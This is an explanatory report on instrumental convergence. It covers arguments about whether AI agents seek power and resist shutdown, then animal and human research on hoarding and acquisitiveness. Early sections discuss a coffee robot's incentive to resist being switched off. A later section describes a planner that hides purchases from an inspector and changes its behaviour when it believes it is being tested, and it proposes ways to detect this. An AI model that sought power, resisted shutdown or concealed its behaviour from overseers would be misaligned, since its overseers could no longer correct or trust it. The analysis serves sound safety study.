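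A commenter on Gallow's draft described an environment in which an agent can improve its technology or gather resources early on, and argued that doing so would serve most random goals. Gallow answered that plans that gather power are more numerous but may also leave more to chance, and he did not know which bias would be stronger. The commenter objected that Gallow was comparing the wrong things, because nearly all of the best plans might begin by improving technology even if any two complete plans are equally likely to suit a random agent. In the hub example, going to A is as likely to be better than going to B through the hub as it is to be worse, but three of the four plans start with the hub. In some environments, then, the tilt could be much stronger than 38 percent against 29.

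*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) identifies cases where the tilt is strong. Tarsney treats power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Survival comes close to this, because a living agent can usually do nothing and get what it would have got by dying. If a position extends the agent's range in every direction, any agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes is practically certain to choose it, and will accept some risk to get it. All-purpose resources such as money and computing power roughly fit this description, though Tarsney admits that saying they help with every end takes a good deal of idealization.

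But most real choices involve giving something up, as the agent at the hub gives up A. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power can predict which of any two an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. With four outcomes, for example, one position might let the agent rule out any one of them and get one of the other three at random. Another might let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. Which position is more powerful depends on the agent's goals. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first position, because it guarantees a satisfactory result, while the second gives only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that cares for only one outcome prefers the second, because it gives a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3.

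The difficulty largely disappears when absolute power is within reach. An agent that could bring about any outcome would have nothing to gain from being in another position, so nearly every goal favours gaining such power unless the costs are high or the alternative is already very good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is informative about AI systems with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may not be very informative about systems in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful cannot hope for that much and seeking power is risky. He does not claim that the goals of actual AI systems will be random.

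### Goals with conditions attached

In his essay for Human Progress, Boudry concedes that the argument for resource-seeking requires only "a thin layer of means–end reasoning", not a lust for power. But he thinks designers can give an AI system goals that, unlike people's, are conditional and limited in time. They could tell it to pursue an aim "only while you are running and subject at all times to further instructions", and add that any resistance to shutdown sets its reward to zero.

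LeCun had made a similar case in 2019, when he said that only very foolish designers would leave out such safeguards. Russell replied that designers already give machines the wrong objectives. LeCun cited Facebook's decision several years earlier to stop maximizing clicks as evidence that companies can correct a bad objective, but Russell took it as evidence that a competent company had deployed one. Richard Mallah, another participant, added that there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective, and that companies have strong incentives to sell AI before they get it right. Facebook could change its objective because the software did not try to prevent the change. A planner might well try, since Omohundro expects almost all systems to protect their goals from modification.

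Boudry's clauses are also harder to write than they look. If the coffee robot gets a reward of 0 for resisting shutdown, disabling the human in advance earns it 0 instead of 1, so it leaves the human alone, for an expected reward of 0.99. But once the human reaches for the switch, complying also earns 0, because the robot can't deliver the coffee after it is switched off. It then has no reason to prefer complying to resisting. Its designers could make resistance worth less than 0, but they would still have to specify what counts as resistance. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could protect itself without killing anyone by putting a forcefield around its off switch, but Russell pointed out that this is one of the things researchers want to prevent.

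None of this shows that the clauses are impossible to write. Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought in 2016 that it was not yet clear how to design systems that reliably avoid these incentives, but they recommended looking for goals that do. Boudry is right that the conclusion depends on the kind of goal a system has. An agent truly indifferent to being switched off would have no reason to protect itself. But his proposal is about how people should build AI systems, and a planner whose makers did not follow it could still conclude that it should seek resources. Even with a time limit, the argument applies until the time is up.

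### Too many possibilities to calculate

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that the maximizer in these arguments could not exist. An agent that judged every step solely by its effect on one final goal could not examine every sequence of events that might be relevant, a difficulty AI researchers call the frame problem. Even in chess, about 30 possible moves at each of some 60 turns allow roughly 4 × 10^88 sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world, unlike chess, has no fixed list of moves.

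Broad subgoals make planning even harder, in Heylighen's view. An agent determined to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider countless problems, such as termites, earthquakes and software bugs, and its remedies would interact. If it replaced wood with metal to stop the termites, it would have to deal with rust. Animals and people cope because they have many partly conflicting values that direct their attention to what is relevant. Heylighen thinks that large language models do something similar. They choose steps that are plausible given the human writing they learned from, so a model asked to design a paperclip factory would not propose using human flesh as a raw material.

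Benson-Tilsen and Soares anticipated part of this objection. They accept that nobody can build a literal maximizer in a realistic environment, but reply that a powerful system that approximates one would probably still take the resources if it could figure out how. They also admit that their model cannot show when a particular system with limited computing power would start to do so.

An agent can choose well without examining every possibility. A shopper can decide to buy batteries before a storm without listing everything that could go wrong. Deep Blue could not search most chess positions to the end of the game, so it relied on the values of its pieces. An agent that cannot foresee which obstacles it will meet has a particular reason to want general-purpose resources, such as money or spare computing power, because these help against many obstacles it never thought of. Limited computation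 may therefore make such resources more attractive. Although an agent could never remove every obstacle, as Heylighen says, it may gain a good deal by removing a few.

His argument is more convincing about extreme plans. A system that considers only plausible steps may never generate a plan that consumes the Earth to prove a theorem, even if that plan would work best. But people often write about earning money, buying equipment and winning influence, so a system that learned from their writing would probably rate these steps as plausible.

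## Telling a drive from a planned subgoal

An animal with an inherited drive to gather resources and a planner with a use for them may gather much the same things. Biologists often use this resemblance to predict which traits selection will favour, by asking what a rational agent would choose if it wanted to survive and reproduce. The philosopher Samir Okasha calls this agential thinking and examines it in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). The comparison between selection and rational choice fails in some cases, and these suggest where to look for behaviour that would distinguish a drive from a plan.

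### Where selection and rational choice part ways

In *Three Differences between Deliberation and Evolution* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that comparing natural selection to rational deliberation can mislead biologists about cooperation. Suppose two individuals meet once, and each can help the other. Helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 unit and raises the partner's by 3. Refusing leaves an individual 1 unit better off whatever its partner does, so a rational agent that cared only about its own fitness would apparently refuse. Selection, however, depends on how helpers and refusers do on average. If helpers are paired with other helpers 70 percent of the time and refusers are paired with helpers only 30 percent of the time, perhaps because relatives live near one another, then helpers average 0.7 × 3 − 1 = 1.1 and refusers average 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so helping spreads.

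Sober conceded that his conclusion depends on the dominance principle, the rule that one should choose the option that is better whatever else happens. Some decision theorists reject this rule. An agent that treated its own choice as evidence about its partner's would expect a payoff of 1.1 from helping and 0.9 from refusing, so it would help.

The *Essay Review of Samir Okasha’s Agents and Goals in Evolution* also counts among the book's contributions its discussion of risk preferences, the discounting of payoffs and intransitive choices (preferring A to B, B to C and yet C to A). Of these, risk matters most for hoarding. Suppose that mild and hard winters are equally common and affect the whole population alike. Animals that do not hoard leave 3.5 descendants each after a mild winter and 0.5 after a hard one, an average of 2. Hoarders spend so much time burying food that they leave only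 1.5 after a mild winter, but they also leave 1.5 after a hard one. An agent that wanted the largest expected number of descendants next year would not hoard. Over one mild and one hard winter, however, the non-hoarders multiply by 3.5 × 0.5 = 1.75 and the hoarders by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so hoarders eventually make up almost all of the population.

A theorist can remove this mismatch too by supposing that the agent wants its lineage to grow as fast as possible in the long run. But even if a rational agent would have chosen a behaviour, the animal may not have chosen it for the same reasons. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, notes that Okasha surveys several notions of agency, from goal-directedness to flexible behaviour to adaptedness. A squirrel's hoarding could count as agency under all of them even if the squirrel doesn't predict winter. To find out whether an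 animal gathers because it expects a certain result, an experimenter has to change the result and see whether the gathering changes.

### Buying spare parts

Suppose two agents each have one machine to repair. Success is worth 1 to them and failure 0, and they can buy spare parts at 0.02 each. The first spare raises the chance of success by 0.05, and each later spare adds a fifth as much as the one before. One agent, a planner, buys the first spare for a net gain of 0.03 and declines the second, which would cost 0.02 and add only 0.01.

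The other agent has a drive. It values every spare at 0.03, whatever the spare does for the repair. At a price of 0.02 it buys too many spares and keeps buying after the repair is over. At a price of 0.04 it refuses even the first spare, which would have been worth buying because it would have raised the agent's chance of success by 0.05.

| Price of a spare | Planner, before the repair | Agent with the drive, before the repair | Planner, after the repair | Agent with the drive, after the repair |
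|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 1 | no limit | 0 | no limit |
| 0.001 | 3 | no limit | 0 | no limit |

When the price falls to 0.001, the planner also keeps buying. It buys a second and a third spare but not a fourth, which would add only 0.0004 to its chance of success. An observer who saw it buy three parts for a single repair could easily mistake it for a compulsive buyer. If spares were free, it would have a reason to take any number of them before the repair, because each would still slightly raise its chance of success.

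The amount an agent buys is therefore a poor test of its motive. A better test is to make the spares useless, for example by changing the machine so that they no longer fit, and tell both agents. The planner then buys none at any price, while the agent with the drive buys as before. Real animals may combine the two motives, as in Samuelson and Swinkels's model of appetite. An agent that valued each spare at 0.03 for its own sake and also wanted it for the repair would pay up to 0.08 for the first one. Once the spares no longer fitted, it would pay up to 0.03.

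### Rats and spoiled food

Psychologists call this kind of test outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and others an aversion to the free food. Researchers usually create such an aversion by injecting the animal with lithium chloride, which makes it ill, around the time it eats. Finally, the rats had access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food. In both of their experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others.

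Every rat, including those in the comparison group, had acquired an aversion to something, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. Because the lever delivered nothing during the test, the rats could not find out by pressing it that it led to a food they now disliked. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever produced this food and that the food had become disgusting. Their appetite was presumably a drive, but they pressed the lever as a means of satisfying it.

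After more practice, rats may keep pressing for a pellet that they would refuse to eat, which makes the pressing a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reports that habits can form after about 360 rewarded presses in the standard procedure, where the lever works throughout a long session. When the lever worked only during a 30-second tone, rats still pressed less for a devalued food after about 1,054 rewarded presses. This was partly because the reward was less predictable. Rats that earned food in every tone formed a habit, while rats that earned the same number of rewards but in only half of the tones did not. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is certain. Unexpected rewards or a change of surroundings can reverse a habit by making the rats sensitive to the outcome again.

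A planned behaviour can also lag behind a change in what the animal wants. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. They made half of the rats ill immediately afterwards and the other half six hours later, a delay long enough that the rats still liked sugar. In a test the next day, the rats made ill immediately performed the second action less than the others but the first action just as often. In a second experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar water again after the illness also performed the first action less.

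Gathering resources is usually an early step towards something else, like the first action in that chain. An agent may keep gathering for a while simply because it has not yet learned from experience that it no longer wants what the resources were for.

People are harder to test than rats. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues report five failed attempts to induce habits in people. In *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026), Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues had 107 students press keys to collect diamonds and gold bars on a screen, both worth money. Some students trained for one day and others for three. They then saw a message that collecting one of the two, for instance gold, would now lose them money. Most students adjusted, and longer training made no difference. Those who kept collecting it were more likely to have misunderstood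 the message.

The same researchers reanalysed two earlier studies that had tried to devalue a snack by having people eat it until they were full. In those studies too, people were more likely to keep working for the snack if eating it had done little to reduce its appeal. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point out that a participant might want to save the food for later, or might think that collecting more would count as doing better in the experiment. Such a person appears to act from habit but is following a plan that the experimenter did not foresee. It is similarly unclear whether people who go on earning long after they have enough are acting from habit or following a plan.

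### Squirrels that have never seen a winter

Devaluation works for learned actions. To study an inherited drive, an experimenter can instead raise an animal without any chance to learn what the behaviour is for. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt did this with red squirrels, which he raised in isolation on liquid food, in cages without soil. When he gave them nuts, they ate some and carried others away. They scratched at the bare floor, pushed the nut down with their snouts and made covering movements with their paws, although there was nothing to cover it with. The squirrels had never experienced a winter, and if they had expected their movements to hide the nut, they should have stopped when they saw it still lying there.

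Wildlife Online's *Squirrel Food & Feeding* describes burying nuts as innate in both red and grey squirrels. Brian Martin, an expert cited by The Irish Times, explains that squirrels have no foreknowledge of the weather and will hoard at any time of year if there is plenty to eat.

This drive is still conditional. Squirrels do not bury food until they are full, so Jacobs (1991) began a food-storing experiment by giving each squirrel 10 to 15 shelled hazelnuts to eat. A squirrel may stop burying food because it has run out of spare nuts or become hungry, so stopping does not show that it was following a plan.

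Waste is not decisive evidence of a drive either. Wildlife Online cites a report that grey squirrels in North America recovered as many as 95 percent of their buried nuts, and another that they may recover as few as 26 percent in years with a heavy crop. The unrecovered nuts need not be a sign of a misfiring drive, because nuts take little effort to collect in such a year, and even a planner collects spares that it will probably never use when doing so is easy enough.

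### Do scrub jays plan their breakfast?

Scrub jays, North American relatives of the crow, are the best-known candidates for animals that store food with a future need in mind. They also have a drive to store. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson report in *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays* that the birds bury stones when they have no suitable food.

Jays nevertheless respond to what happens to their stores. Clayton and colleagues describe an experiment in which jays could bury peanuts and their favourite food, wax worms. The birds came back the same afternoon or four days later, after the experimenters had replaced the buried worms with unpalatable ones. After two rounds the jays were burying fewer worms than peanuts, and by the fourth they had almost stopped burying worms. They still preferred fresh worms to peanuts when they could eat either immediately.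 Rats, by contrast, kept storing food in places where it spoiled or disappeared within 45 minutes.

The jays could have learned this without looking ahead. A bird that finds a spoiled worm may remember burying it and become less inclined to bury worms. Caroline Raby and colleagues (2007) ruled out this explanation by letting scrub jays store food only once. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. On six mornings, each jay had access to one of two compartments. One always contained food for the first two hours, and the other never did. The food was powdered, so the birds could not bury it. On the sixth evening, they unexpectedly received food they could store and had access to both compartments.

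The eight jays stored an average of about 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and about 5.4 in the other, according to the review *Time in mind*. They had already eaten their fill, so hunger at the time does not explain the difference. In a second experiment, each compartment offered a different food for breakfast, and the jays preferred to store in each one the food it had lacked.

The results are what one would expect from birds that plan for the next morning, but the psychologist Sara Shettleworth proposed a simpler explanation, which Amodio and colleagues call compensatory caching. Jays may tend to store a food wherever they have found less of it, which would spread out their supplies and help protect them from thieves. A bird with that tendency would pass both of Raby's tests without planning ahead.

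Amodio and colleagues designed an experiment in which the two explanations predict opposite results. Nine Eurasian jays visited three compartments in rotation over nine days, while two foods alternated from day to day. As a result, the food a jay had found less often in a compartment was the one due there next. A jay that planned would store the other food there, because that food would be missing, while a jay that compensated would store the food it had found less often. The jays did neither and spread their stores roughly evenly. A second experiment with eight of the birds alternated food with no food and produced the same result.

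This experiment does not refute Raby's, because it used a different species and a much harder pattern, in which a bird had to follow a two-day and a three-day cycle at once. But it lends no support to planning, and Raby's first result comes from only eight birds. Other evidence is also mixed. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that Canada jays, unlike scrub jays, did not store more food in places where they had learned to expect no breakfast. It also cites experiments in which both scrub jays and Eurasian jays appeared to store food for needs they did not feel at the time. Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis dispute such claims. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, they argue that the birds did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable later.

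Jays also seem indifferent to how long they must wait. In *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, the birds stored as much food when they could recover it after 49 hours as after one. They may value all these delays equally, or they may not represent delays at all. On the present evidence, scrub jays have a drive to store food and adjust that drive to their experience, but it is uncertain whether they predict the next morning.

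### Are plans more context-sensitive than drives?

Planning has a clear advantage over a drive when the goal can be completed and the agent knows when it has completed it. A planner who buys parts for a repair stops buying once the repair is finished, even if spare parts are cheap. A planner can also adjust to circumstances that neither it nor its ancestors have met, if it predicts the results correctly. A drive responds only to the cues that selection or experience has attached to it. Squirrels respond to a full stomach and a supply of nuts, presumably because both accompanied good opportunities for hoarding in the past. But the squirrels in Eibl-Eibesfeldt's cages did not respond to the absence of soil.

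Many drives are satiable, however, which makes them hard to distinguish from plans in ordinary conditions. Suppose an agent's drive values the first spare part at 0.03 and each further one at half as much as the last. At a price of 0.02, it buys one spare and stops, as the planner does. At 0.001, it buys five and the planner buys three. The two agents differ clearly only if they learn that the parts don't fit before buying any. At 0.02, the planner then buys none, while the agent with the drive still buys one.

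Inherited strategies can also depend on circumstances in complicated ways. Clayton and colleagues describe jays that stored most of their food in shaded places when another jay was watching, but showed no such preference in private. The watched birds put about 20 percent of their food in well-lit places, and these were the items they later moved when alone. In another experiment, jays that had stolen food from others moved their stores after being watched, while jays that had never stolen hardly did so. Clayton and colleagues infer that experienced thieves anticipate theft. That is plausible, because the jays never had a chance to recover the food they moved, so moving it was never rewarded. But selection could also have produced jays that are disposed to move food only after they have stolen. With enough inherited rules like this, an animal would act like a planner in any situation its ancestors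 had often faced, and only an unfamiliar situation would distinguish the two.

Planned subgoals can be as persistent as any drive. If the planner wants to keep its machine running for as long as possible, the repair work never ends. A hungry animal stops eating when it is full, but an open-ended goal gives the planner no equivalent stopping point. If each spare extends the machine's expected life by an amount worth 0.002 and costs 0.001, the planner will buy spares without limit.

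A planner may also stop gathering because someone is watching. Suppose an inspector will confiscate everything if he finds more than one spare. At a price of 0.001, the planner would like three spares, but it buys only one while he is there and the other two after he leaves. Its behaviour depends heavily on context, but its reason for wanting the other two never went away. An agent with a simple drive would reveal it by buying the extra spares in front of him.

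This makes devaluation tests less reliable for a planner that understands it is being tested. If it thinks that buying useless spares would lead the inspector to restrict it later, it may decline them even if it would buy them in private. An experimenter can address this by independently varying whether the spares are useful and whether the agent believes it is being watched. An agent with a simple drive will buy in all four combinations. A planner with no reason to conceal its purchases will buy whenever the spares are useful, and a planner that conceals them will buy only when the spares are useful and it believes no one is watching.

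## Which mechanism explains human acquisitiveness

Philosophers and psychologists have proposed at least three explanations for why people keep gathering wealth and power when they already have enough. People may be planning for an insecure future, they may have inherited a desire for possessions, or they may have learned to want for its own sake something that was once only useful. The evidence about people is less direct than the evidence about rats. Experimenters can make a food unappealing to a rat and see whether the rat still works for it, but they can't make money worthless to someone who has spent decades earning it. Much of the evidence about people comes from laboratory games and from societies in which people own very little.

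### Hobbes, evolution and Mill

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), attributed to everyone a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only when they die. He explained this desire as a result of planning rather than a drive. A person who would be content with moderate power may still seek more, he argued, because he cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what he has. For example, if a household needs 10 sacks of grain to get through the winter and thieves may take half of whatever it stores, it has to store 20 to be safe, even though it wants to eat only 10. Hobbes also defined a man's power as his present means of obtaining some future good, so by his definition people seek power for the sake of something else. If insecurity were the whole explanation, people who became secure would stop seeking more. Hobbes did not claim that it was, since he wrote only that the hope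 of greater pleasure is "not always" the cause.

According to the evolutionary account, ancestors who wanted possessions left more descendants than those who were easily satisfied, and people today have inherited that desire. Models by Robson and by Samuelson and Swinkels show that selection could produce such a desire. A simple inherited drive for possessions should appear in very different societies and persist even where more possessions are of no use.

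John Stuart Mill thought that people acquire the desire for money during their own lives. In chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism*, he wrote that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", but that people can come to desire it for itself because they associate it with the things it buys.

The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, extended this idea to motives in general. He held that an adult's motives grow out of earlier ones and then continue without them, so the connection is "historical, not functional". A miser may have learned thrift when he was poor, and become more miserly long after the poverty ended. A businessman who has been secure for years may work himself into ill health, or even back into poverty, to carry on with his plans. Allport also cited experiments in which rats that had learned a task when hungry often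 performed it when full, and rats that had learned a long, difficult path to a goal kept using it for a time after learning a short, easy one.

The rats and the businessman are different cases. A rat that takes the long path has a habit, but the businessman may be planning all day, and if so, he has learned a new final goal. His response to the collapse of his trade would show which he had. A man with only a habit of going to the office would not know what to do, while a man who wanted money for itself would look for another trade. Allport's cases of misers and businessmen are also anecdotes with other possible explanations. The businessman might fear ruin, as Hobbes would expect, or he might want to outrank his competitors.

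### Earning more chocolate than one can eat

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that rising productivity would let people work far fewer hours a century later. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) reports that output per hour in the United States more than quadrupled between 1950 and 2012, while the average working year fell only from 1,963 hours to 1,790. Americans may be saving for retirement, emergencies or their children, or may simply like what the extra money buys, so these figures don't show that they earn too much.

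The psychologist Christopher Hsee and three colleagues designed the experiments in *Overearning* (2013) to remove all such reasons. Each participant sat at a computer, listening to pleasant piano music, and could earn chocolates by pressing a button that interrupted the music with a short noise like wood being sawed. "High earners" needed 20 presses for each chocolate and "low earners" needed 120. Participants could eat what they had earned afterwards, but they knew from the start that they could not take any leftovers home.

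High earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3, while low earners earned 2.5. The high earners pressed the button at least 214 times and the low earners about 300 times. High earners needed one sixth as many presses per chocolate, yet they did more than two thirds as much work. Earning only the 4.3 chocolates they ate would have taken them 86 presses. Hsee and his colleagues call this mindless accumulation, a tendency to work until one is tired rather than until one has enough.

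A planner who was unsure of her appetite might sensibly earn a few spare chocolates, but probably not this many. Suppose she has a 1 in 20 chance of wanting an eleventh chocolate. Earning it for 20 presses makes sense only if eating it would be worth at least 400 presses. The low earners stopped after two or three chocolates, when another would have taken 120 presses. If that choice was sensible, people valued even a third or fourth chocolate at far less than 400 presses.

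In another experiment, earning too much was harmful. Participants earned jokes and then had to read all of them within three minutes, so each additional joke left less time for the rest. The best number was about 6.6, or 27 seconds per joke, but participants earned 11.3 on average, or 16 seconds per joke. Participants who were first asked to think about how many jokes they wanted earned 6.9 and reported being happier. Precaution can't explain the 11.3 jokes, since the extra ones made the others less enjoyable. An appetite for gathering doesn't explain them well either, because a simple question probably wouldn't remove such an appetite. Most likely, the participants were able to plan but didn't do so until prompted.

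The participants don't seem to have enjoyed the work for its own sake. The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* describes a further experiment in which some participants learned, when they reached 12 chocolates, that they could earn no more. They listened to fewer noises than participants without a limit and rated themselves as happier.

These results count against Hobbes's account as a complete explanation, because nobody could take the chocolates away or store them for later. They support him only in showing that people plan when reminded to. They fit learning better, since extra earnings are worth something in most jobs, and a person who has worked for years may keep earning without asking whether this is still true. However, Hsee and his colleagues did not show where the tendency came from. Participants might also have taken the earning phase as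 a test of diligence, and those asked how many jokes they wanted might have inferred that it wasn't. Hsee says only that the findings may apply outside the laboratory.

*When enough is not enough* (2020) reports a similar experiment with 153 people, in which those who scored higher on a greed questionnaire earned further beyond their needs. A follow-up survey of 297 people suggested a reason: greedy people considered pursuing wealth more important, but found the work no less unpleasant. This looks more like Mill's love of money than absent-mindedness. In a further study, 185 people took part in one session and 133 in a second. Participants exceeded their needs by less the second time, so they had learned something from the waste, but they still earned too much, and the greedy still did so more than the rest.

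It is also unclear where greed comes from. A large study of Chinese adolescents, cited in *Further tests of the scarcity and luxury hypotheses in dispositional greed* (Hoyer, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2021), found more greed among those from better-off families. We would expect the opposite if poverty taught people to hoard, as Allport supposed of his miser. Children may learn greed from luxury, or greedy parents may become richer and pass their greed on, through genes or by example.

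Planning leads people to do too much when they can't tell how much is enough. Dohmen and Shvartsman's *Overexertion of Effort under Working Time Autonomy and Feedback Provision* reports a laboratory experiment in which people who received no feedback worked more than they needed to, as a precaution against missing a reward that depended on their output. Feedback can reduce or remove the uncertainty behind such effort. Hobbes's reasoning about rulers is similar, except that rulers can never get this feedback, because no one can tell a king whether his army will be large enough in ten years.

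### Money as a tool and as a drug

Money is a useful test of the evolutionary account because it is recent. Lea and Webley (2006) observe in *Money as tool, money as drug* that evolution easily explains most strong human motives. Hunger and sexual desire direct people to things that matter for survival and reproduction, and related species have similar motives. The desire for money has neither property. No other animal has anything obviously like it, and money has existed for only about 3,000 years, which Lea and Webley consider too short a time for much genetic adaptation.

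Three thousand years is about 120 human generations. The replicator equation implies that carriers of a gene for loving money would need nearly 4 percent more descendants than other people in every generation for the gene to rise from 1 percent of a population to half of it in that time. That advantage is large, though not impossible. Lea and Webley's other argument, that people who grew up without money quickly start using it when they move to a society that has it, is harder to rebut. They conclude that nobody can reasonably speak of a "money instinct".

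Lea and Webley offer two explanations of why people want money. According to Tool Theory, people want money only because they can exchange it for things they already want, such as food and shelter, which makes it a planned subgoal in this report's terms. According to Drug Theory, money triggers wants that selection installed for other purposes. Nicotine similarly acts on receptors in the nervous system that did not evolve for tobacco, and saccharin tastes sweet without providing nourishment. Animals can make the same kind of mistake about things they see. Male grayling butterflies will chase a cardboard disk as if it were a female, and greylag geese will try to hatch an Easter egg. Lea and Webley suggest that money may act on human instincts for trading and for playing with objects. They think that Tool Theory alone leaves some behaviour towards money unexplained, and that Drug Theory has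 to supplement it.

The commentary *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006) objects that the distinction between tool and drug is too loose to be of much use in explaining money, and that it applies equivocally even to sex, food and drugs. The objection has some force, because Lea and Webley allow Tool Theory to count display and social protection as further uses of money. The theory can therefore explain a rich man who keeps earning to impress his neighbours, and it is hard to think of a purchase or a hoard that would refute it. The same commentary says that problem gamblers are literally, not just metaphorically, like drug addicts. But these gamblers commonly lose money, so they may crave the gambling rather than the money.

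The withdrawal of a banknote from circulation is a rough devaluation test. Most people stop working for the note, although it looks the same as before, whereas the butterfly chases the disk because of the disk's appearance. This response favours Tool Theory for most people most of the time. It does not settle the question, because a trading instinct might respond to other people's willingness to accept the note. It also does not count against Mill, because someone who has come to love money for itself loves it *as money*, and would presumably lose interest in notes that were no longer money.

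If the instincts Lea and Webley propose are real, selection would have contributed to the love of money even though it never favored that love itself. But their theory leaves too little room for Mill's account. They say that a biological psychology of the motive can treat money only as a tool or a drug, yet someone might start by treating money as a tool and come to want it for itself through years of association, without money resembling anything they want by instinct.

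### Foragers who accumulate little

Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014) report in *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* that the Hadza, hunter-gatherers who live around Lake Eyasi in northern Tanzania, own little beyond bows, arrows, knives, clothes and whatever else they can carry. Their camps of about 30 people move every four to six weeks, when the food nearby runs low. They eat food immediately after finding it, store none, and divide what they bring to camp almost equally. If someone has two knives, people with none will ask for the second. Apicella and colleagues compare this sharing to a tax of nearly 100 percent.

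P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies* quotes the anthropologist James Woodburn, who divided foraging societies into two kinds. In immediate-return societies such as the Hadza, people consume the yield of their work soon after doing it and place little emphasis on property rights. In delayed-return societies, people wait longer for the yield, often because they first invested work in something like a boat or a net, and property matters more to them. Both kinds live on wild food, so foraging itself does not prevent accumulation. There is also no reason to think the two kinds differ in an inherited desire for possessions.

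At first sight the Hadza are a counterexample to the evolutionary account, but at least three explanations fit what they do.

A planner in a Hadza camp would not accumulate either. Suppose a second knife takes 3 hours to make and would save its owner 5 hours of work. If other people claimed nine in ten such knives, making one would save the owner only half an hour on average, less than the time it took to make. Having to carry goods to a new camp every month or so makes them worth even less. On this explanation, people have an ordinary wish to be better off, but accumulating goods does not serve it.

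A conditional drive would produce the same behaviour as planning. Squirrels do not bury nuts until they have eaten enough, and selection could have given people a drive to accumulate that switches on only when they see goods they can store and defend. Finally, the Hadza may follow a norm of sharing that they learned as children, and obey it even when keeping something back would benefit them. This explanation is hard to distinguish from planning because a planner must also take the norm into account, since other people's demands make a second knife not worth acquiring.

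These explanations predict different behavior if someone found a private, safe place to keep things. A planner would start storing things as soon as they learned of it. Someone who had internalized the norm would hesitate even if nobody could find out. Someone with a conditional drive would store things only if conditions there resembled those that had triggered the drive in the past.

Tourism has brought about something like this change. About one car of tourists a week came to the area around the village of Mangola in the high season of 1995, and 10 to 20 a week came in 2010. Tour companies pay the Hadza for the visits. According to Apicella and colleagues, the Hadza there now make more bows and arrows than they need, in order to sell them, and buy food and alcohol in the village. The change took about fifteen years, which is far too short for selection to explain it. A drive that ancestral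 cues switch on is also an unlikely explanation, because the Hadza's ancestors had no tourists. The Hadza near Mangola saw a new way to get things they wanted, and took it. But they mostly wanted food and drink, and making spare arrows for sale is not hoarding, so the example shows planning more clearly than acquisitiveness.

None of this directly shows how early humans lived. Modern foragers differ a good deal from one another and their customs have their own histories, so the fact that equality is common among them does not show that it was innate in our early ancestors. *The Evolution of Equality* (2024) recounts that many anthropologists made this inference.

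Evidence from apes, by contrast, supports the evolutionary account, at least for rank. Hawkes, in *Hunting and the Evolution of Egalitarian Societies*, notes that all the great apes have male-dominance hierarchies and none has wealth, so the poverty of mobile foragers is not enough to explain why they lack chiefs. The want for rank also has parallels in other species, while the want for money does not. If people inherited a want for rank from the ancestors they share with apes, then in societies where wealth brings rank they would have a reason to gather wealth without limit, because others can always overtake them. The Hadza share out their surplus, so they cannot gain rank by accumulating wealth.

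### Do people value things more because they own them?

Apicella and colleagues also tested the endowment effect, which is narrower than acquisitiveness: the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it. In a classic experiment on this effect, some people received a coffee mug and others a chocolate bar, and everyone could trade for the other item. About 90 percent in each group kept what they had, although people who could choose freely between the two split about evenly.

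Ninety-one Hadza adults in Tanzania took part in a trading experiment, 46 from camps near Mangola and 45 from camps that tourists rarely reach. Each received a packet of biscuits that they could exchange for a different packet, and then a lighter that they could exchange for a different lighter. Items were assigned at random, so people with no attachment to what they received should trade about half the time. The *Online Appendix to Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (2013) reports that Apicella ran the experiment privately, in Swahili, on her last day in each camp, when researchers normally give presents. In one version, participants held the item before deciding whether to trade. In another, a coin toss in front of them determined which item they owned, and nobody touched the items until afterwards.

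People in the isolated camps traded 53 percent of the time, and people near Mangola only 25 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the isolated camps runs from 43 to 64 percent, so people there may still be slightly attached to their possessions, but much less than people in the mug experiment. Apicella and colleagues think it unlikely that people who cling to their possessions had moved towards the tourists, because only 3.8 percent of social ties among people in the camps near Mangola and west of the lake linked the two areas. People in isolated camps closer to the village were also no more attached to their things than people farther away.

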